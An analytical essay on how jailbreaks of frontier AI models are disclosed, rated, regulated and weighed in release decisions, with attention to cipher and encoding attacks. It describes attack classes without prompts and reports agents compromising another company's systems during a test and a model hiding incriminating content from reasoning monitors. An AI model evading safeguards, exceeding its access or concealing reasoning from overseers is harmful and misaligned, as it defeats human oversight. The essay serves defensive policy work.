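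Anthropic published part of such an account after a reported jailbreak in June 2026. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". This is far more useful than only saying that the problem is fixed, but it leaves open what counts as a case. If the cases were repeated tries by an attacker, and each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. If they were variations on the technique, and the same 1% always got through, an attacker would only have to find one variation in that 1%.

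Shared terms would make such reports easier to compare. Anthropic has started developing a common standard for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. But severity ratings won't show how many ciphers a company tried unless the standard also requires companies to report the number of attempts in each class.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, but someone outside the company still needs to read them. Anthropic already leaves material out of its public risk reports, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator could read the withheld material, and the three laws differ most on regulators' access to it.

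### What the law requires

The table summarises the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Covers jailbreak results? | Yes | Only as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk | Much as in California |
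| Who sees them? | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
| What may the company redact? | Almost nothing for the AI Office; sensitive details for the public | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Similar material |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing and document it. The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet this and other duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

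Under that chapter, safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, and the code gives jailbreaking as an example. The company must test whether people can get around the safeguards, and the more its safety argument depends on them, the more rigorous the testing must be. Fable 5's public release depended on its safeguards, so their testing should be very thorough. The code largely lets the company choose which attacks to test, so whether ciphers get a separate test depends on what the company and the AI Office regard as the state of the art.

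The company reports the results and the safeguards' limitations in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It normally has to provide the report by the time it releases the model in the EU, and it can't redact this version unless national security law requires it to. So the AI Office can see weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish, and can ask for more information if the report is vague.

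The public gets much less, because a company publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A model report could therefore include a separate success rate for encodings without anyone outside the company and the AI Office knowing.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself, which is valuable for encodings because a company's report can only describe the ciphers the company thought to try.

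### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators to check whether those safeguards work.

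The company must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specifically require jailbreak results, so the company has to summarise them only where they form part of these assessments.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this further. It covers only certain kinds of incidents, and only if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon qualifies, as does a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that gives a human hacker a few useful answers may therefore fall outside the definition, even though Anthropic and OpenAI devote much of their published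 jailbreak testing to cybersecurity.

A company may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A working cipher would clearly qualify. The company has to describe each redaction and explain the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years. Requiring a description is useful because it should at least let readers know that something is missing.

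SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that called its biology safeguards robust while concealing a universal jailbreak could violate this rule, but one that wrote nothing specific about encodings probably wouldn't, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

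Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers both the European and Californian rules. Under it, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without refusal training, and Anthropic considers their findings in its launch decisions.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version lawmakers passed that June would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. For encodings, that would have meant recording which ciphers the testers used and how often each one worked, even if the public never saw those records.

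The amended law follows California's much more closely. Large developers must publish a framework and report on the risks of new models, and they can redact sensitive material on similar grounds. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply to any system cards published in 2026.

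## Who should be told when someone finds a way through?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak should normally tell the model's developer first, then any other developer whose model it works on, and publish only after those developers have had time to respond. Roughly this order has been standard in computer security for decades. It's harder to follow with jailbreaks, partly because many companies provide no way to report one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

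### Coordinated disclosure in software

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an online shop's login page reveal other customers' orders. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher privately sends the shop enough detail to repeat the attack. The shop confirms the flaw and fixes it, and the researcher then publishes an account so that other shops can check their own pages. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* encourages organisations of all sizes to set up a process for such reports, because the reports contain valuable information for improving security.

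The finder usually sets a deadline, since a company that could delay publication forever would have little reason to hurry. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

A coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies. The best-known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has taken reports, arranged fixes across companies and published advisories since 1988. No single company can suppress a finding that goes through it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want a similar coordinator for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper, who has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, both have experience of reporting them.

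### Why jailbreaks fit this process badly

A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that flaws in machine-learning models come from data instead of a programmer's logic, so they are often harder to identify precisely but can still be easy to exploit. A company that learns of a new cipher can train a classifier to block it, but the classifier may miss a variation or block more harmless requests. This makes it hard to say when a fix is finished and the finder can publish.

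Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google has cited the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run a disclosure programme for them. They reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. With encodings, one recognisable cipher is fairly easy to block, but blocking every code that a user could invent may be impossible. Even if a lasting fix takes years, a company that knows about a cipher can watch for it in the meantime, so the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a poor reason to turn reports away.

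A jailbreak is also more likely than most software flaws to work on several companies' products, because different models learn to read many of the same encodings. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A notice from the AI security group 0DIN (2026) about one technique, not necessarily an encoding, lists 17 models from ten companies.

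Waiting for all ten companies to fix the problem takes a long time. If each independently had a 90% chance of fixing it within 45 days, the chance that all ten would do so would be only 35% (0.9^10). Some of the listed models also have downloadable weights, and nobody can fix the copies people already have, so a finder who had to wait until every model was safe could never publish.

A cipher can also work only partly, unlike a flaw in the shop's login page, which either reveals other people's orders or doesn't. The cipher might work one time in five, get answers only to mild questions, or produce answers that are wrong. The finder and the company can then disagree about whether there is anything to fix, as Pliny the Liberator and Anthropic did in June 2026.

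The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, a post written with the NCSC in September 2025, considers how much of the software approach to disclosure applies to jailbreaks. It covers programmes that pay for jailbreaks and programmes that only accept reports of them. The advice draws partly on the institute's experience judging a Gray Swan competition, according to the trade publication Professional Security.

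Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the main recommendations. A programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The company should look for weaknesses and deal with them before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing. That last recommendation is especially useful for encodings, because one wrong character can change what an encoded request means, and cipher text is hard to copy accurately from a screenshot.

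AISI and the NCSC broadly supported these programmes but warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge a jailbreak's severity, how to handle one that works on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. Companies have since differed widely in how public they make their programmes.

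### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The table compares three of these routes.

| Programme | Who can take part? | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
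| Anthropic, universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Only with consent |

The biology programmes pay well but require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets them reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, and almost nothing else. In return, they get the test questions and free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's latest model. This access is valuable to people testing encodings, who may need thousands of attempts and could otherwise lose their accounts.

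In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered the full reward for a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could choose to pay less for a partial success. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so someone whose cipher worked on three of the five questions might earn little and still be unable to publish it.

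Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open. Participants don't sign an NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made it open because of outside pressure after the US government's order against Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe. The timing is consistent with this, but there is also a decent reason to treat biology differently. A software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, but there is no similar fix once a model has given out the recipe for a biological weapon. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not the fact that a cipher once worked.

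Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, in Anthropic's case, when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about biological or chemical weapons. Someone who uses the form still needs to know when they can publish and whether they can warn anyone else.

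Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, if they have such programmes at all. Google users can mark a reply as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both options and found that neither let them describe the jailbreak method. For an encoding, the method matters most because it also works on other questions.

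SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from engaging with reports, because a written record of a risk could later help prove negligence. That's possible, but one email doesn't show why the company didn't reply.

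### 0DIN's notice about character substitution

A finder can also go through an intermediary such as 0DIN, which Mozilla founded in 2024 to reward people who responsibly report weaknesses in AI models. 0DIN's notices show how to disclose an encoding-based jailbreak without giving away the prompt.

0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Character Substitution" Tactic* is a public notice about an attack that replaces characters and also manipulates the model's instructions. It includes the class of attack, the affected models (DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), a severity rating and a short description, but no prompt. A developer can learn from it to test character substitution, and an attacker learns little more than that.

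0DIN received the report on July 2, 2025, and published the notice more than a year later, on July 13, 2026. Both companies had released newer models by then, so the notice came too late to help most people who were deciding whether to use the old ones.

0DIN also sells the full prompts and variations to customers of its threat feed. Defenders need real examples to test their safeguards, and the sales may help pay for rewards. But the prompts stay secret only if the customers keep them secret, so 0DIN has to be careful about whom it accepts.

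0DIN rated the jailbreak's severity as low and its social impact as minimal, although the test topics included anthrax and a nerve agent. These ratings may be right if the answers were vague or easy to find elsewhere, but readers of the free notice cannot check.

### Legal protection and secrecy

People who test a model's safeguards usually have to break the company's usage rules, because they must ask for things the rules forbid. In software, companies often address this by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

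Anthropic offers researchers a legal safe harbour in its general bug bounty policy of May 2026, but the policy is unclear about jailbreaks. They are out of scope, yet Anthropic asks people to report them by email. The safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, so someone who tests a cipher and emails the result can't be sure of protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this as a general problem with programmes that exclude jailbreaks. Companies could easily solve it by extending the safe harbour to jailbreak research, even when they don't pay for it.

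One company's promise also doesn't bind the others. A researcher who wants to test a cipher on five companies' models needs permission from all five, and some of them have no programme that covers jailbreaks.

The same Anthropic policy supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. Anthropic gives other companies 30 or 45 days when it reports a flaw to them, and it could reasonably accept a similar limit on its own response.

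The NDAs for the biology bounties go further and still apply after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this protects the companies' reputations more than the public. Outsiders don't learn how many universal jailbreaks the bounties found or how long the fixes took. Anthropic published such counts for Fable 5's bounties before launch, so a company can evidently report totals without helping attackers.

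Secrecy can also drive away the people whose help companies need. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their findings. One said the work suited their interests well but the NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, but someone who dislikes the terms can post the jailbreak publicly instead. Anthropic has also warned that people may sell jailbreaks if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

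The best argument for an NDA is that a researcher who publishes too early could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose a narrower agreement. It would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let the researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also allow reports to governments and other affected companies. For an encoding-based jailbreak, the agreement would also need to keep the encoding rule secret.

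### Telling the other companies

The biology bounties don't clearly permit a participant who finds a jailbreak in one company's model to tell a second company that it works on theirs too. The first company can warn the second, but it may not know that the other model is also vulnerable, and it gains little by helping a competitor. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an agreement to share this kind of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much its members use the agreement.

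In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator said that a new technique worked on all the major models, and withheld it for a disclosure period. In June, Pliny had taken the opposite approach with Fable 5, posting screenshots on X soon after the launch. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Anthropic doesn't consider that kind of leak a security problem and publishes such prompts itself.

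Withholding the July technique was the more responsible choice, because every developer would need time to respond if the claim was true. But a claim about an unpublished technique is weak evidence that the technique works. "All major models" could mean that the technique got one mildly forbidden answer from each model, or that it got all of them to comply with a majority of harmful requests. Pliny could have let a trusted third party test the technique and publish only how many harmful requests each model complied with.

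Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them, and warn every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period, it would help the finder publish, and would pay them from a fund that the developers support. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so it could benefit from a larger role for outside testers. But the proposal would also spare finders from having to approach each company separately.

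Part of a system for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage, and it can help only if developers respond to the reports.

Governments could also be told, especially when a jailbreak could help with a serious attack. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promises to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so the government can test them independently. The promise depends on what counts as "significant", and until recently the industry had no common way to decide.

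### Anthropic's severity scale

Software companies have a standard way to rate flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with other companies. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on scores on four axes.

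| Axis | What gets a high score | What gets a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level help that existing tools can't give | Help that is already available elsewhere |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill with AI models | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

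Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. An expert hacker who knows little about AI might find a jailbreak's output very useful but struggle to get the jailbreak to work. In that case, the jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The company adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. It can't lower this level, but it can raise it if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance because the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, can't be fixed soon, or is worse when combined with another jailbreak. This rule is sensible for companies that grade their own models, since they have more reason to understate a problem than to exaggerate it. But a company that wants a lower level can still give lower scores.

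If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the other axes aren't scored. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but it would add no capability today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

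### Rating a public cipher

Suppose someone posts a simple cipher on a public forum and it gets a model to answer questions about hacking. Discoverability gets the full score because the cipher is public. Breadth is high if the cipher works for many kinds of attack, as a general encoding might. Ease of weaponization is high if people with little experience of AI models can paste in encoded text and quickly get something that works. The rating then depends on capability gain.

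If weaker models that anyone can use give the same help in plain English, the capability gain is zero and the cipher is rated CJS-0. If the cipher gets the model to write working exploits that no other available tool could produce, all four scores are high and the rating would be at or near the top. The gain is lower, but not zero, if the model makes so many decoding mistakes that only an expert can tell which exploits are worth trying, because the attacker then has to supply much of the skill.

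A cipher's rating may fall when a competitor releases a model that gives the same help openly, or rise when the cipher works on a more capable model. Companies should therefore rate CJS-0 ciphers again at each release. A zero means the cipher isn't dangerous yet, but it may still have revealed a gap in the classifier.

The draft is also unclear about what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with publicly available resources, which include other AI models. Suppose the same cipher works on two equally capable models from different companies. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both could score the capability gain as zero, even though the cipher gives attackers something they couldn't get before. The companies could avoid this by ignoring help available only through a jailbreak that can still be fixed. They could still count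 help from a downloaded model that anyone can jailbreak, because attackers will keep that help whatever the companies do.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These commitments are useful, but it is very late to guarantee an immediate response when attackers are already using a jailbreak against a power grid.

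The scale covers only cyber misuse, so a cipher that unlocked instructions for a biological weapon would get no CJS rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want equivalents for other catastrophic risks. They object mainly that companies now grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria, and look better when they report fewer serious ones. The published draft makes the criteria for cyber jailbreaks public, but companies would still do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such decision in its published statistics.

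## How do jailbreak findings affect the decision to release a model?

When testers find a jailbreak before launch, the company usually changes how it releases the model instead of cancelling the release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 while AISI was still extending a jailbreak of it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September after finding new jailbreaks in its own searches and adding protections against them. Each company judged the remaining risk acceptable under its safety framework, and neither framework sets a jailbreak success rate that would have blocked the launch.

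### From a capability level to a decision

The three main frameworks work in roughly the same way. Each company defines levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one needs certain safeguards. Staff collect evidence that the safeguards work, and a senior decision-maker judges whether the evidence is good enough. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the frameworks that OpenAI published in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published in September 2025.

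| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, plus the Frontier Compliance Framework | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Levels | Four thresholds in the policy; two cyber tiers in the compliance framework | High and Critical | Critical capability levels |
| What the safeguards must achieve | Make reliable jailbreaking difficult | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Support an adequate safety case |
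| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A company governance body |
| What prompts another look | A much more capable model, and regular risk reports | New evidence about capabilities or safeguards | New red-teaming results or threat analysis |
| Encodings mentioned? | Not in the policy | No | No |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one for automated research. A model at the lower weapons threshold can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to protect these models with classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", red-teaming,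 bounties and vetted exemptions. These protections date from May 2025, when Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that they met the policy's standard at the time.

The "at least as robust" standard is hard to apply to encodings. A new classifier might block more of the old attacks than its predecessor but miss attacks written in a cipher that only the new model can read. The policy doesn't specify which attacks the comparison should use.

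The policy also recommends standards for the whole industry. At the lower threshold, a developer should make a strong case that its protections are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". At the higher one, which covers novel weapons, even well-resourced groups should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". Both standards use the word "reliably", so a cipher that occasionally produces an answer might be tolerable, but one that works on request after request would not be. Anthropic expects to meet the lower standard but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

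Anthropic's closest reference to encodings is in non-binding plans from October 2024, which remain on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to update its classifiers regularly to cover new "jailbreaks, and obfuscation techniques". If it couldn't patch a jailbreak immediately, it would change the model's instructions in the meantime. That could work against a known cipher, since the company can tell the model to refuse anything written in it, but the model would then also refuse to help with harmless puzzles that use the cipher.

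Anthropic has loosened its commitment to pause. The first version of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite firmly commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over competitors, though it can still choose to pause at other times. Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace. If Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing its risks with those that competitors already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision.

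A new jailbreak isn't among the events that require a fresh risk analysis under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic does respond to jailbreaks through its bounties and severity ratings, but the policy wouldn't require the chief executive to reconsider a launch if someone jailbroke the model the next day. This omission is strange because so much of the safety argument depends on the classifiers.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet its legal duties. When it announced the framework, Anthropic listed cyber offence alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage and loss of control.

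Under OpenAI's framework, resistance to jailbreaks is one way to show that malicious users can't access a dangerous capability. Red-teaming, bounties and benchmarks can serve as evidence. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, when a model reaches a critical level for misuse. Its framework lists detecting and patching jailbreaks among the possible safeguards. Red-teaming after release feeds into the safety case, so a new jailbreak can affect the release decision more directly than under Anthropic's policy. But this applies only to models that have reached a critical level. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was below that level in a given domain, FAR.AI could jailbreak it there for a few hundred dollars and the framework would not require a delay.

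### How Anthropic decided on Fable 5

The compliance framework has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods, but large operations still need people. A Tier 2 model can carry out complete operations by itself and develop new offensive techniques. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic put the underlying model, Mythos 5, in Tier 1.

Tier 1 covers a very wide range of ability. In a test of exploiting Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them. Based on these results, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 needed more safeguards than earlier models had, even though it hadn't reached the higher tier. I think that decision was clearly right, and it suggests that the tiers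 are too broad to settle a launch decision.

Similarly, in biology, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower weapons threshold. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the higher one, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one harmless exercise, six small teams used the model to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic added broad biology classifiers to Fable 5 as a precaution.

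Anthropic then had to decide what the cyber classifiers should block. In its later account of these safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as developing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it can better restrict access to people it trusts.
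- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning public systems, many of which fall within the safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and fixing known flaws, which the classifiers should allow.

The classifiers consistently flagged cyber work during capability tests, and flagged requests normally go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the conclusion applies only to users who don't attempt a jailbreak.

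The Firefox results give a rough idea of how much a jailbreak could raise the success rate. If a jailbreak got past the classifiers in half of all trials without impairing the model, and the other half fell back to Opus 4.8, the success rate would be about 49%, the average of 88.4% for the unimpaired model and 8.8% for the fallback. A cipher that worked in only 5% of trials would raise the rate from 8.8% to about 13%. An attacker could raise these rates by retrying after each failure, but a cipher might lower them by making the model worse at the task.

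Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for "several days". Within hours, AISI had a jailbreak that worked on single questions but not yet reliably on long tasks. Anthropic still released the model, and wrote at the time that it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

By that reasoning, AISI's jailbreak was a problem Anthropic could keep working on after launch. This is defensible, since the extended attack was still unreliable. But Anthropic published the "several days" expectation on launch day, alongside the test results, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the figure before or after seeing the results. It also hasn't described a result that would have delayed the launch.

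### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest rating in its framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones. In separate expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

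A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both. It paused some training for two weeks in August and held back certain larger runs for longer. The pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. Jailbreaks weren't the main reason for the pause, because OpenAI was also worried about what a model might do without a malicious user. It's impossible to say how much of the delay came from jailbreak findings.

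The effect of jailbreak findings on the safeguards is clearer than their effect on the release decision. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more jailbreaks and gave it stricter refusals for accounts that seem high-risk. It also made the safeguards better at taking several conversations into account. This could help against encoding-based jailbreaks, because a user can explain a code in one conversation and send the encoded request in another.

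OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and released it on September 3. Most of the detailed jailbreak results came out with the system card on release day, so outsiders had two days to respond to the decision with almost no evidence. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or how they weighed the cyber jailbreak prompts that Astra failed to refuse without its other safeguards.

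OpenAI also released Astra knowing that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become less reliable. In its release-day overview, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Those tests covered models hiding their own behaviour, often on instruction, not users sending ciphers. Still, a company that hopes to catch an encoded request by reading the model's reasoning should check that the model writes the decoded request there.

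Fable 5 was in Anthropic's lower tier (Tier 1) and Astra was at OpenAI's highest level (Critical), but both companies blocked advanced cyber work for the public and allowed it for selected users. The ratings aren't comparable across companies, so they don't show that Fable 5 needs weaker protection against jailbreaks than Astra.

### Choices between release and refusal

A company that isn't satisfied with its safeguards can release a restricted version of the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* describes a public version of Astra that will review code for security problems and patch them but refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. This version is weaker only because of its refusals and filters, so a jailbreak could restore much of the capability OpenAI restricted.

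**Vetted access** lets people with a good reason use the blocked abilities. OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, who protect widely used software. It also planned a biology programme that would give researchers Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones. Lifting one set of safeguards at a time is sensible because virologists rarely need to write exploits. Vetted users don't need a cipher for the work they're approved to do, so encoded text from one of their accounts may mean that someone has stolen the account.

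**Fallback** lets a company launch with a cautious classifier, but it passes suspicious requests to a model that is much easier to jailbreak, as Anthropic's automated attacker showed with Opus 4.8. Whenever the company changes the fallback model, it has to check again that the model is too weak to do serious damage.

**Data retention** helps with attacks that the safeguards miss. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and people who reach the models through other companies' services. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic had been considering such a change for some time, and by April 2026 it had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards.

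Retaining conversations is especially useful against encodings. A single encoded message may look like noise to a classifier, but once someone reports the code, the company can search its stored conversations for everyone who used it. If conversations are kept for 30 days, a report 20 days after the first use comes in time to find all of them, while a report after 45 days comes too late for the first 15 days. A longer period would catch more misuse, but the company would also hold more private data from customers who have done nothing wrong. Retention also can't undo harm, so it's a poor substitute for blocking where a single answer could be disastrous.

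A company can launch a model expecting someone to find a jailbreak if it can make **rapid fixes** and follow them with regression tests. Anthropic promised to update Fable 5's defences quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, and OpenAI has a team that investigates reports around the clock. These measures depend on the company learning about the jailbreak, and an attacker who keeps a working cipher secret may go unnoticed for months. A promise of quick fixes should therefore count for less in a launch decision when the company has little ability to detect misuse itself.

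### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The companies' frameworks let each developer decide what counts as robust enough. FAR.AI has proposed a common minimum, which Timm and colleagues call the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no "known or readily discoverable" version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

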